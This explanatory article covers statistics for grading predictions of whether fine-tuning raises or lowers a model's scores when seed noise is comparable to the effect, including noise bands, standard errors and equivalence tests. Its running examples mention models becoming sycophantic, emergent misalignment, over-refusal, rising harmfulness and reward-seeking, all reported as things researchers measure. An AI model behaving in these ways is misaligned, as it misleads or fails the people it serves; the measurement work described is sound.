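# Scoring directional predictions when the observed change falls within noise

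## What is being predicted, and why small changes are hard to score

A directional prediction is a forecast of whether a measured quantity will rise or fall, made before anyone knows the result. In machine learning, the quantity is usually a test score or the rate of some behaviour, and the prediction is about how it will respond to a change in how developers train a model. People make these predictions, and AI systems now make thousands of them. They are hard to grade when the observed change is small, because training the same model twice in the same way also gives two different numbers. Many of the changes people want to predict are no bigger than that difference.

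Suppose a developer is about to fine-tune a chat model, that is, train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. A forecaster reads the dataset and predicts that fine-tuning will make the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users who are wrong. The model gives sycophantic answers to 12.0% of the test questions before fine-tuning and 12.8% afterwards. Whoever scores the forecast has to decide whether this rise of 0.8 percentage points makes the prediction correct.

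The rate rose from 12.0% to 12.8%, as the forecaster predicted. But suppose the developer repeats the whole exercise with the same data and settings, and the rate comes out at 11.3%. Now the forecaster looks wrong, although neither the forecast nor the dataset has changed. Whether 12.8% supports the prediction depends on how much the rate varies between identical runs, and we can't work that out from 12.0% and 12.8% alone.

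### Two runs of the same recipe

Runs of the same recipe differ because training involves random choices, such as the initial values of some weights and the order of the training data. A number called the seed fixes those choices. Changing only the seed gives a second run of the same recipe.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in their seed. They compare this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they had already spent several weeks and built five more datasets chasing smaller differences.

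The usual summary of such a spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a single run and the average of the runs. To compute it, we square each run's distance from the average, add the squares, divide by one less than the number of runs, and take the square root. The three Greek runs have an average of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and seed variance is the variance of a result across runs that differ only in their seed. The standard error is how far the average of n runs typically lands from the average of endlessly many. It equals the standard deviation divided by √n, which is about 2.5 points for the three Greek runs. Averaging more runs reduces the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many runs.

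With these terms the sycophancy case becomes a calculation. The observed change is the measured difference between the changed model and its baseline, here 0.8 percentage points. The true change is the difference that would remain if the developer could run and measure both recipes without limit and average the results. Take the 12.0% as exact, since the model before fine-tuning is one fixed model and the developer can test it as often as necessary. Suppose the true change is zero, and that repeated fine-tuning runs scatter around 12.0% in a bell curve. If their standard deviation is 0.2 points, a run as high as 12.8% would turn up about once in 30,000 tries, and the forecaster deserves the credit. If it is 2 points, a run that high turns up about a third of the time. (Where the baseline is itself a single training run, its noise comes in as well. If both recipes are equally noisy, the difference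 between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one.)

A standard deviation of 2 points would not be unusual. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) measures a behaviour close to sycophancy, which is how often a model gives in when a panel of other models presents it with a wrong answer. On 400 questions, the rate was 75.75%, 78.00% and 79.50% in three runs that differed only in the seed used to pick which wrong answer the panel would push. The model was the same each time, so all of the variation came from the test. In a variant with the panel in the assistant role, the three rates ranged only from 97.50% to 98.25%. A rise of 0.8 points would be well within the 3.75-point spread of the main version but slightly larger than the 0.75-point spread of the variant. Noise depends on the measurement and the model, so a figure borrowed from elsewhere may be badly off.

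The direction of a change can be clear even when the noise is large. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, five times for each pairing, with a new seed each time. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. But fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, so a forecaster who predicted "up" would have been right with any of the seeds. The direction of a smaller effect was much less certain. The models built on Llama gave more harmful answers on average when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. But the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have reached a different conclusion, as Fraser and colleagues point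 out.

Studies often have only one fine-tuned model per condition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset in a study of emergent misalignment, the tendency of narrow fine-tuning (on insecure code, say) to cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Each combination has a single seed, because more seeds would have taken far more computing time, and the authors say that their error bars leave out part of the variation between training runs. The omission could matter a good deal for this behaviour, since only 2 of the 12 open-source models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) showed emergent misalignment consistently across seeds.

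A real change can still be too small to matter. With enough runs, a developer could show with high confidence that a dataset raises sycophancy from 12.0% to 12.8%, and then reasonably ignore the increase. The smallest effect that matters is the size below which a true change would make no practical difference. It depends on how the model will be used, not on the noise, and the evaluator has to set it before seeing the results.

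### Who makes these predictions

Training is slow and expensive, and a forecast is cheap. That is most of the reason why anyone wants one.

Some forecasters screen training data before use. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models read a fine-tuning dataset and estimate the probability that it would meaningfully increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy, so that developers could repair the data before a misaligned model exists. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the same goal in *From Data to Behavior*, but used the model's internal representations. They averaged its representations of the training data, added that average to its activations while it answered test questions, and observed how its answers changed. OpenAI researchers instead predict a model's safety before release by simulating its deployment.

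Others use forecasts to decide which experiments to run. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the gain from each proposed change. Predictions for sixteen proposals cost about $6, while one typical experiment cost roughly $127. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used predicted gains as the reward for training another model to propose improvements, because they estimated that 25,600 real runs would have taken about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

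It is often fair to ask for the direction of a change. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces 29 model lineages through post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on bulk text. Post-training made some models yield more to users and others less, so someone who always answered "up" would often be wrong. The median shift was 0.11 on the paper's scale. The direction differed even between two versions of OLMo-3 7B, with the Instruct version yielding less often after post-training and the Think version more often.

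Shifts of that size are easy to score, but smaller ones are not. Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen3-14B on harmless instructions that touched on safety topics, and its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 41.85%. Their method had predicted 47.25%. The predicted direction was right if the 1.1-point rise is a real change and not noise.

### One run, or the average of many

"Sycophancy will go up" can mean that the rate in the next run, with its particular seed, will be above 12.0%, or that the recipe raises the rate on average over seeds. The forecaster and the grader have to agree on one meaning before the result is in. Otherwise, the forecaster can later choose whichever meaning makes the prediction look right.

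Two systems from October 2026, built by overlapping teams at Amazon and several universities, predict different quantities. Wang, Liu and colleagues ask for the median gain over repeated runs. Their forecast ĝ should approximate Median[g(s)], where s is the end state of one run, drawn from all those the proposed change might produce, and g(s) is that run's gain over the unchanged reference. Lin and colleagues ask for the outcome of "the single run specified by the supplied randomness and controls", and specify in their prompt that this is not an average or a median across seeds.

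Nobody can work out what a given seed will do without running the experiment, so a forecaster should predict much the same number for a single run as for the average over seeds, namely the middle of the range of likely results. The two forecasts differ in how confident the forecaster may be and in what counts as a miss. Suppose that in the sycophancy case the true change is exactly +0.8 points, the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, and the forecaster knows both facts for certain. The forecaster can then say "up" with complete confidence for the average over seeds, but should put the probability of a rise in a single run at only 66%, because about a third of seeds will land below 12.0%. A forecast of a single run is partly a forecast of noise, so even a forecaster who understands the recipe perfectly will be wrong about one time in three. If the developer averaged 25 runs, the probability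 of an observed rise would climb to about 98%.

Even when the target is explicit, the result used to grade a forecast may not match what the forecaster was asked to predict. Wang, Liu and colleagues ask for a median but grade each forecast against a single run. For one of their environments, which trains a small model on mathematics, they reran the unchanged reference 21 times and found a standard deviation of 0.586 percentage points. They caution that this figure does not measure how much the changed recipes vary. If the changed recipes do vary about as much, and in a bell curve, a forecaster who knew every median exactly would still miss the recorded results by about 0.47 points on average. The best forecaster in their comparison missed by 0.91 points, and under that assumption some of the error would come from run-to-run variation.

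The median and the average can also fall on opposite sides of the baseline. If the three Greek runs were the only possible outcomes, each equally likely, and the baseline had a fixed score of 75.0 (an invented figure), the median run (76.2) would be above the baseline and the average (73.8) below it, because one run in three collapses. A forecast of "up" would then be right about the median, wrong about the true change as defined above, and right about a single run two times in three. The median and the average agree when the scatter is symmetrical, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their own runs occasionally collapse in this way.

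Whether to predict the result of a single run or the average across seeds depends on the use. A developer who will train one large model only once may well want a forecast of that run. Someone choosing between datasets or recipes needs the average, since the next team to use the recipe will have a different seed. The average is also the fairer target for judging whether a forecaster understands training, though it takes more runs to measure.

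### An invented set of 200 outcomes

An evaluator who accepts that some observed changes are too small to have a trustworthy direction needs a third label, "no change", besides "up" and "down". The noise band is the range around zero within which an observed change gets this label, and a result inside it is a no-change outcome. Wang, Xu and colleagues take a similar approach, treating shifts in a model's preferences below a preset threshold as no shift.

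A prediction can be a two-way call, which must be "up" or "down", or a three-way call, which may also be "no change". Three-way calls fit the labels, but many forecasters only say "up" or "down". To score them, the evaluator needs a tie rule, which sets how much credit a two-way call gets when the outcome is "no change".

In an invented set of 200 outcomes, 50 are up, 30 are down and 120 are no change. The base rate of a label is its share of the outcomes, so the base rates here are 25%, 15% and 60%. Most forecasts of a rise would fail in this set, which is realistic enough, since only about 22% of the test cases of Chen and colleagues counted as a meaningful increase.

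Base rates matter because they reward people who know nothing. On the invented set, somebody who makes three-way calls and says "no change" every time is right 60% of the time without reading a single dataset. The chance rate is the expected score of a stated predictor without skill, such as this one or a coin-flipper, under the same labels and the same tie rule. At the other end is the ceiling, the highest expected score that any predictor could reach given the tie rule and the noise in the labels. It can sit well below 100%, as the 66% in the sycophancy case suggests. Skill is the part of a score above the chance rate, usually as a fraction of the distance available:

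skill = (score − chance rate) / (ceiling − chance rate)

A predictor who scores 70% where the chance rate is 50% and the ceiling is 90% has a skill of 0.5.

Suppose one predictor makes a two-way call on each of the 200 invented outcomes. Its accuracy is 27.5% if the tie rule counts calls on no-change outcomes as wrong, 57.5% if it counts them as half right, 68.75% if it excludes them, and 87.5% if it counts them as right. The same calls can therefore look worse than a coin flip or impressive. The chance rate also depends on the tie rule, so none of these figures means much until it is compared with what a predictor without skill would score under the same rule.

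## Measuring how much results vary when nothing has changed

An evaluator can label an outcome "no change" only after learning how much the score varies when nothing has changed. To measure this, the evaluator trains the unchanged recipe several times with different seeds, evaluates every run the same way, and computes the standard deviation of the scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise doing this before any other experiment. They did it late in their own project, and the reruns invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

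Every run should use the same machine, prompts, sampling temperature and scoring code, and the same language model if one grades the answers. *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that one unchanged model scored from 65.62 to 67.76 depending on which machine ran the test. That gap was larger than two of the effects under study (0.16 and 0.98 points), so the researchers compared only scores from a single sweep on one machine, where a shift common to both models cancels out.

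### Where the variation comes from

Chance affects a score through the initial weights, the order of the training data, the answers the model happens to give, and the choice of test questions.

Researchers can vary the initial weights and the data order separately. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) covers nine training runs of a small language model, some with a new data order, some with new initial weights and some with a new overall seed. At the low point of a temporary dip, accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% across all nine runs, and from 19.3% to 36.3% across the three with a new data order.

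The answers vary because language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request and then comply when it is repeated. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) puts the average rate of such flips at 19.4% at a sampling temperature of 1.0. The rate was still 7.8% at a temperature of 0, where the model should always choose the most likely word.

The test questions are a sample from all possible questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting error "data noise" and gives an example. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and both would give the same answers every time. B still isn't reliably better, because either count would typically change by about 5 (the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5) with a fresh set of 100 questions.

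When sources of variation are independent, the total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their variances. If training contributes a standard deviation of 2 points and sampled answers contribute 1 point, the total is √(4 + 1), or about 2.24 points. Removing all the randomness from the answers would only reduce the total to 2 points. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore find the largest source first.

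Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the sources separately for small agents that search grid maps for a ball. The experiment used 30 seeds for each of two agent designs, and every finished agent played the same 64 test maps three more times with its weights fixed. Maps do the job that questions do in a test of a language model. With questions in their place, the variance of an average score is

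variance = σ²(run)/n + σ²(run × question)/(n·q) + σ²(answer)/(n·q·k) + σ²(question)/q

Here n is the number of training runs, q the number of questions, and k the number of answers sampled per question in each run. The first term is the seed variance. The second covers questions that happen to be easier for one run than for another, and the third covers the randomness of the answers. The last covers differences in question difficulty that all runs share, and it drops out when both models answer the same fixed questions and the conclusions are limited to those questions.

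Each term shrinks only when its own source of variation is sampled more often. For the simpler of the two agent designs, the four variances were 0.0032, 0.0184, 0.1313 and 0.0911 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the last term, the mean score from one training run that plays each of the 64 maps once has a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Playing every map three times reduces this to 6.5 points, while averaging three training runs reduces it to 4.3. For a claim about new maps, the last term contributes a separate standard deviation of 3.8 points, which more training runs do not reduce.

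The evaluator doesn't always need to separate training noise from the noise in sampled answers. If each rerun gets one ordinary evaluation, the spread between reruns already includes both, and so does an observed change. Separating them matters when deciding whether to do more training runs or sample more answers per question.

### The standard error of a difference

When the baseline comes from training runs too, an observed change has noise from both sides. Suppose that the baseline and the changed recipe each have n runs, and that the runs of both scatter with standard deviation s. Each average has a variance of s²/n. The two averages are independent, so the variance of their difference is 2s²/n, and its standard error is

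s√(2/n)

With s = 2 percentage points and three runs on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two means is 1.63 points. If the numbers of runs differ, the formula becomes s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With one changed run and three baseline runs, the standard error is 2.31 points, and adding more baseline runs can't bring it below 2. Splitting the four runs evenly gives 2 points.

An even split is often impractical, because many changes share one baseline. Suppose a developer tries 50 changes, with one run each, against the same three baseline runs. Going from three baseline runs to ten takes only seven more runs and reduces the standard error of all 50 comparisons from 2.31 to 2.10 points. It also reduces the error in the baseline average, which shifts all 50 observed changes in the same direction. With three baseline runs, that error is typically about 1.2 points. If the baseline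 average is too low, a forecaster who tends to predict "up" will look better than they are.

Pairing can reduce the standard error further. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so noise that the scores share makes it smaller. Using the same test questions usually helps a lot, since similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the standard error of a difference falls from about 6 points to 4 when the analysis compares the models question by question, and to between 1 and 2 when it also averages over many sampled answers.

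Sharing a training seed may not help at all. The two agent designs in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment used the same 30 seeds, and their scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the two designs' scores on the same seed were uncorrelated, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 12 points per seed. The published interval for the average gap, 20.8 to 29.5 points, implies a standard deviation almost exactly that large. Once the architecture or the dataset changes, the same seed may lead to quite different weights and a different data order.

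### How uncertain the standard deviation is

All of these formulas need s, which is only a rough estimate of the true standard deviation σ when it comes from a handful of runs. If the scores are normally distributed, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% interval for σ as a multiple of s.

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end | Interval if s = 2 points |
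|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × s | 32 × s | 0.9 to 64 |
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.3 × s | 1.0 to 12.6 |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.9 × s | 1.2 to 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.8 × s | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.76 × s | 1.5 × s | 1.5 to 2.9 |

With three runs, s also understates the noise about 63% of the time.

The three Greek runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, for which Kirouane and Petrocheilos report an interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. They also calculate that detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level with 90% power takes about 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × s/Δ)² runs per recipe, where s is the standard deviation. With s = 4.4, their largest effect (6.3 points) needs about 11 runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points needs about 40. But three runs are too few to estimate the required number reliably, because it depends on the square of s. At the two ends of their interval, the 6.3-point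 effect would need 3 runs per recipe or about 400.

For sampled answers, Wang estimates noise with much less computation by measuring how much the answers to each question vary and averaging over the questions, instead of comparing whole-test scores. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five repeats, this made the variance of the noise estimate about 500 times smaller. The method works because the model draws its answer to each question independently. It fails for training seeds, because changing the seed shifts the answers to many questions together. In the Greek study, changing the seed cut one model's success on logic statements whose correct label was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, but did not affect its success on the other two kinds of statement. Measuring this kind of variation requires more training runs or some substitute for them.

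### Better estimates from few runs

If several recipes are about equally noisy, the evaluator can pool their reruns into one estimate of the noise. The pooled variance is the average of the recipes' variances, each weighted by its number of runs minus one. For a recipe with only two runs, the variance is half the squared difference between them. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses this method for 16 combinations of design choices in small language models. One combination had five runs and the other 15 had two each, which gives 4 + 15 = 19 degrees of freedom, the same as 20 runs of a single recipe. The pooled standard deviation was 0.0036 nats (a unit of prediction loss). Comparing the 16 runs that include a given choice with the 16 that don't then has a standard error of 0.0036 × √(2/16), or about 0.0013 nats. The researchers warn that the combinations shared data streams,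 so their errors may be correlated, and that two seeds per combination are too few to show whether the variances are equal.

The effects of different changes may be very unequal in size. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, trained a small language model for five minutes at a time on a desktop computer. They tried every combination of three changes to the recipe, with five runs of the unchanged recipe and three of each other combination, for 26 runs in all. The pooled standard deviation was 0.038 bits per byte, the unit in which they scored prediction error. Changing the model's depth produced a gain about nine times that large, and changing the batch size produced one about three times that large. The effect of doubling a learning rate was too small to distinguish from the noise.

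They then predicted that changing depth and batch size together would help by more than the sum of their separate gains, and that a repeat with ten new seeds per recipe would show this clearly. The extra gain was 70.7 thousandths, in the predicted direction, but the 95% interval ran from −13.5 to 154.8. The standard error was 1.6 times what the pooled figure implied, because the changed recipes were much noisier than the unchanged one. The standard deviations were 11.1 for the unchanged recipe, 34.8 and 44.9 with one change, and 111.9 with both.

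Rerunning only the baseline can understate the noise in a comparison. With three baseline runs and one run of the recipe with both changes, an evaluator who assumed both recipes were as noisy as the baseline would estimate a standard error of about 13 thousandths, when the correct figure is about 112. Pooling all four recipes would give a standard deviation of about 63, which is far too large for the unchanged recipe and far too small for the one with both changes. If the budget allows only a few extra runs, some of them should go to the changed recipes.

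**Late checkpoints.** Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. The score wobbles from one checkpoint to the next, and measuring that wobble requires no additional training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether it could stand in for seed variance. They trained 20 models of a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy across these runs were also noisy across the last few checkpoints of a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for in a straight-line fit.)

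A high R² means that late checkpoints can identify the noisier benchmarks, but the two standard deviations may still differ, so an evaluator who wants a figure in percentage points should still train a few seeds to learn how to convert one to the other. Checkpoints from one run also share a seed. If one seed in three collapses, as may have happened in the Greek study, the last checkpoints of a healthy run won't show it. Heineman and colleagues studied capability benchmarks during initial training, so it is an open question how well the substitute works for a behaviour like sycophancy after a short fine-tune.

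An evaluator can also use late checkpoints to reduce the noise, by averaging their scores. Heineman and colleagues did this for directional predictions that use the better of two small models to predict which training data will produce the better large model. Averaging over checkpoints raised the accuracy of these predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of their 30 tasks.

A **benign control** is a run with a change that should not affect the score. Zanolini and Le renamed a variable in their training code, which has no effect on the computation, and compared 20 runs of the renamed code with 20 fresh runs of the original. The renamed version scored better in 8 of the 20 comparisons. If someone had predicted that the renaming would help, a grader checking only the direction would have marked that prediction correct 40% of the time.

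When the baseline is one fixed model, as in the sycophancy example, there is no baseline training to repeat. A benign control then means fine-tuning that model on data that should not affect the behaviour. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes such a control for GPT-2, a small language model, with five seeds. The researchers expected three other training conditions to shift the model's preference between two ways of phrasing a sentence. The average shifts were +0.73, −0.43 and −0.29, and every seed shifted in the predicted direction in all three conditions. The control shifted by +0.05, +0.01, +0.06, −0.02 and +0.04. The standard deviation of these control shifts, 0.03, directly measures the noise, and the average shifts in the other three conditions were about ten times as large or more.

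The control rose in four of five seeds, which may be luck or a small drift that any further training would cause. Drift can be much larger. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) added a new training objective to a model that predicts how an environment responds to actions, and its prediction error on one task fell by 91.8%. The same amount of ordinary further training reduced the error by 93.1%. The next section uses controls like these to set a floor for the noise band.

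A graded score is usually less noisy than one that turns the result into a yes or no. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed a threshold twice in a row. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in this verdict between seeds, and replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of 30. Detecting a 10-point gap between the two designs would take 93 seeds with the verdict and 11 with the plain success rate. Heineman and colleagues similarly replaced accuracy with the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, results from small models then predicted the ranking of larger ones 76.7% of the time, up from 46.0%. Changing the measure changes what is being forecast, so the forecaster has to know about the change beforehand.

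### How large the noise is in practice

Noise can vary widely between tests of the same model. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with the same ten seeds on each of a dozen language tasks. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.06 points on one task and 16.83 on another. (The paper labels these figures as variances, but its formula takes the square root.) Individual answers can also change a lot between runs when average accuracy is fairly steady. On a task about word meanings, the standard deviation was 2.77 points, yet two runs gave the same answer to only 80% of the questions on average. A forecast of a model's answer to one question is therefore subject to much more noise than a forecast of its overall score.

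An estimate of run-to-run variation from an earlier recipe can mislead, even on the same test. *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that three runs of an earlier recipe differed by only 0.16 points on 608 mathematics questions. Two runs of a newer recipe, with only the seed changed, differed by 13 to 15 times as much.

Even without retraining, evaluation can be noisy enough to hide an effect. Cheung and He used their models to plan actions on three simulated tasks, and tested each model on 50 attempts per evaluation. When they first evaluated the unmodified models with several seeds, success on a cube-moving task ranged from 58% to 84%. The largest effect of any intervention on any task was 4.9 points.

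The 26-point range and the 4.9-point effect come from different tasks. On the block-pushing task, which produced the effect, the unmodified model ranged from 84% to 96%, a spread more than twice the size of the effect. Cheung and He could detect the effect only because they averaged over three training seeds and three evaluation seeds, and used the same evaluation seeds for both models. Their 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points, but they call such intervals indicative because three training seeds are too few for an exact one. On the cube task, one intervention appeared to change success by +6, −4 and +6 points with three different evaluation seeds, so anyone scoring a directional prediction from a single evaluation would have got a different answer with the second seed.

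Measurements of safety and behaviour scores after fine-tuning show the same unevenness. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three recipes that teach Qwen3-8B when to refuse requests. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for the rate of unsafe answers and 8.0 points for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. Each figure is the maximum over as many as 12 stages of training, so typical gaps were smaller. The researchers conclude that the large effects of their training data are reliable, but that small differences are not stable. The 9-point range in harmfulness that Fraser and colleagues found over five seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. They set the temperature to zero, so that range includes no variation from sampling answers.

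Some behaviours are steadier. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tunes models on invented documents to change what the models believe about how they will be graded. It repeats one setting five times, with a new sample of documents each time, and describes the resulting ranges as "remarkably tight". Those ranges include the noise from scoring each run on about 200 to 245 answers. But the repeats cover only one model and one setting, and because they varied the documents, they don't show what would happen with different optimiser seeds.

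Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, compared two ways of implanting a belief in a model and measured how well the model could still tell real things from made-up ones. Across three seeds, their new method's advantage ranged from 37 to 44 points. That 7-point range is larger than many of the changes forecasters try to predict, but the effect here is so large that its direction is not in doubt.

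### Which error bar to use

Researchers disagree about whether the spread between seeds is the right standard for judging a change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think it is. Researchers who compare fine-tuning recipe A with recipe B assume that running A again would give much the same score, but the error bar they usually report covers only the choice of test questions. For the Greek test that error was ±3.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variation as roughly twice as large, which seems to come from comparing ±3.4 with the 7.7-point range of their three runs. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, as is usual, it is more consistent to compare the standard error for the questions, 1.7 points, with the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points. The lower end of their interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 points, which is still above 1.7.

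Wang calls the variation between training seeds "an intuitive standard" that "does not correspond to the statistical standard". One objection is that reruns on a fixed test can't reveal data noise. If every seed gave identical answers, the spread would be zero, but B's lead of 52 to 50 in the true-or-false example still wouldn't show that B is better. The other objection is that some seeds produce models that really are different. When training fails completely, the resulting model is worse by any statistical test, and treating its score as ordinary noise hides that. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than chance would explain on one question-answering benchmark, and less common on another.

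The two sides are answering different questions. Wang's standard is for comparing two finished models to see which would do better on new questions of the same kind. How either model might have turned out with another seed doesn't matter for that comparison. Someone who wants to know whether a recipe would have the same effect again needs the spread between seeds. Neither error bar can replace the other, and Heineman and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, a benchmark with low statistical noise but high variation between checkpoints.

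Most directional predictions in this field are about training recipes, so their error bars should include the variation between seeds. That is enough for a prediction about a specific test, such as "Fine-tuning on this dataset will raise the sycophancy rate on this test", because the questions are fixed. For a claim about behaviour in general, such as "This dataset makes models more sycophantic", the error bar also has to include the variation from the choice of questions.

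In the sycophancy example, suppose the test has 1,000 questions, 120 answers are sycophantic before fine-tuning and 128 afterwards, and 60 answers became sycophantic while 52 stopped being so. The standard error from the choice of questions is about √(60 + 52)/1,000, or 1.1 points. The standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, as before. Someone comparing these two models would use 1.1 points, and someone asking whether the recipe raises the rate on this test would use 2. For the general claim, adding the two variances and taking the square root gives about 2.3 points, which is slightly too high because both figures include some of the randomness of the answers. The observed rise of 0.8 points is smaller than all three.

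## Setting the noise band and labelling outcomes

Once evaluators know how noisy a score is, they can decide how large an observed change must be to count as "up" or "down". They usually put the edge of the noise band at one of three places:

- k × s, a fixed multiple of the seed standard deviation s, usually with k = 1 or 2
- t × s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), a significance threshold, which is the standard error of the difference times a multiplier t that lets noise alone cross the edge in (say) 5% of cases
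- δ, the smallest effect that matters

A multiple of s is easy to calculate and easy to get wrong. In a bell curve, about 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the average, so ±2s looks like a band that noise will rarely cross. But that percentage applies to one run and its own long-run average. When an evaluator compares one run with one run, both are noisy, and their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41s. If nothing truly changed, an evaluator with a band of ±1s will label 48% of outcomes as moves, and one with a band of ±2s will label 16% as moves. Getting down to 5% takes ±2.77s. (In the sycophancy example ±2s does work, because the baseline is a fixed model and only one side is noisy.)

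The table shows how often each band produces a false move when the true change is zero, the seed standard deviation is known to be 2 points, and the smallest effect that matters is 3 points.

| Band | One run against one | Three against three | Ten against ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1s (2 points) | 48% | 22% | 2.5% |
| ±2s (4 points) | 16% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% significance threshold | 5% | 5% | 5% |
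| ±δ (3 points) | 29% | 7% | 0.1% |

Only the significance threshold keeps the rate constant, because it narrows from ±5.5 points to ±1.8 as the number of runs grows.

In practice s is an estimate, so the multiplier t must be larger to allow for error in it. With three seeds against three and an estimated s of 2 points, t is 2.78 and the 95% band is ±4.5 points. With one run against three, only the three baseline runs can supply s, so t is 4.30 and the band is ±9.9 points. If the true rise were 5 points, the observed change would land above that band about 2% of the time. Pooling s across several equally noisy recipes, with 19 degrees of freedom in total, would narrow the band for one run against three to ±4.8 points.

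The smallest effect that matters works as a noise band only when there are enough runs to keep noise from crossing it. If a single run is compared with another single run, 29% of unchanged outcomes would cross the band. A significance threshold has the opposite weakness, since even a trivial change will cross it with enough data. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models' scores differ significantly between the two languages, but all four differences are 4.8 points or less, below the benchmark's 10-point margin for a practical difference. An evaluator would label these outcomes as moves under the significance threshold but "no change" under the margin.

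A significance threshold for labelling the effects of recipe changes also has to include variation between seeds. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares two seeds of one language-model configuration and finds a significant difference of 0.013 in prediction loss (interval 0.005 to 0.021). With one run per seed, that interval can reflect only noise from the test data. Using such a threshold here would mean recording a move even though the recipe was the same.

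### "No change detected" and "no change shown"

Suppose three runs of a changed recipe average 1 point higher than three baseline runs, with s = 2. This difference is well inside the ±4.5 band, so the label is "no change". But the 95% interval for the true change runs from −3.5 to +5.5 points, and the recipe may well have raised the score by 4. The label means only that the evaluator did not detect a change with three runs per recipe.

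*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) distinguishes "no evidence of a difference" from "evidence of no meaningful difference". The usual way to get the second kind of evidence is equivalence testing, which pharmacologists developed to show that a generic drug acts like the original. It reverses the burden of proof by having the evaluator assume that the true change is at least as large as δ and then try to rule that out.

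The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formulas. With D for the observed change and SE for its standard error, the evaluator calculates

t(lower) = (D + δ)/SE  and  t(upper) = (D − δ)/SE

A large positive t(lower) rules out a true fall of δ or more, and a large negative t(upper) rules out a true rise of δ or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the true change is smaller than δ in either direction. Equivalently, the whole 90% interval around D must lie between −δ and +δ. A 90% interval is enough because the true change can't be both a large rise and a large fall, so the risk of wrongly declaring "no change" stays at 5%.

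With three seeds a side and s = 2, the 90% interval extends 3.5 points either way. If δ is 3 points, the interval can't fit between −3 and +3 even when the observed change is zero, so with that s an evaluator can never show that the effect is below 3 points. With ten seeds a side, the interval extends only 1.55 points either way, and the evaluator can show that the effect is below 3 points if the observed change is under about 1.4 points.

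The "never" holds only for a given s. If the true standard deviation is 2 points, three runs a side will sometimes land close together by luck and give a much smaller estimate. When the true change is zero, this lets about 15% of comparisons with three runs a side pass. With ten a side, nearly 90% pass.

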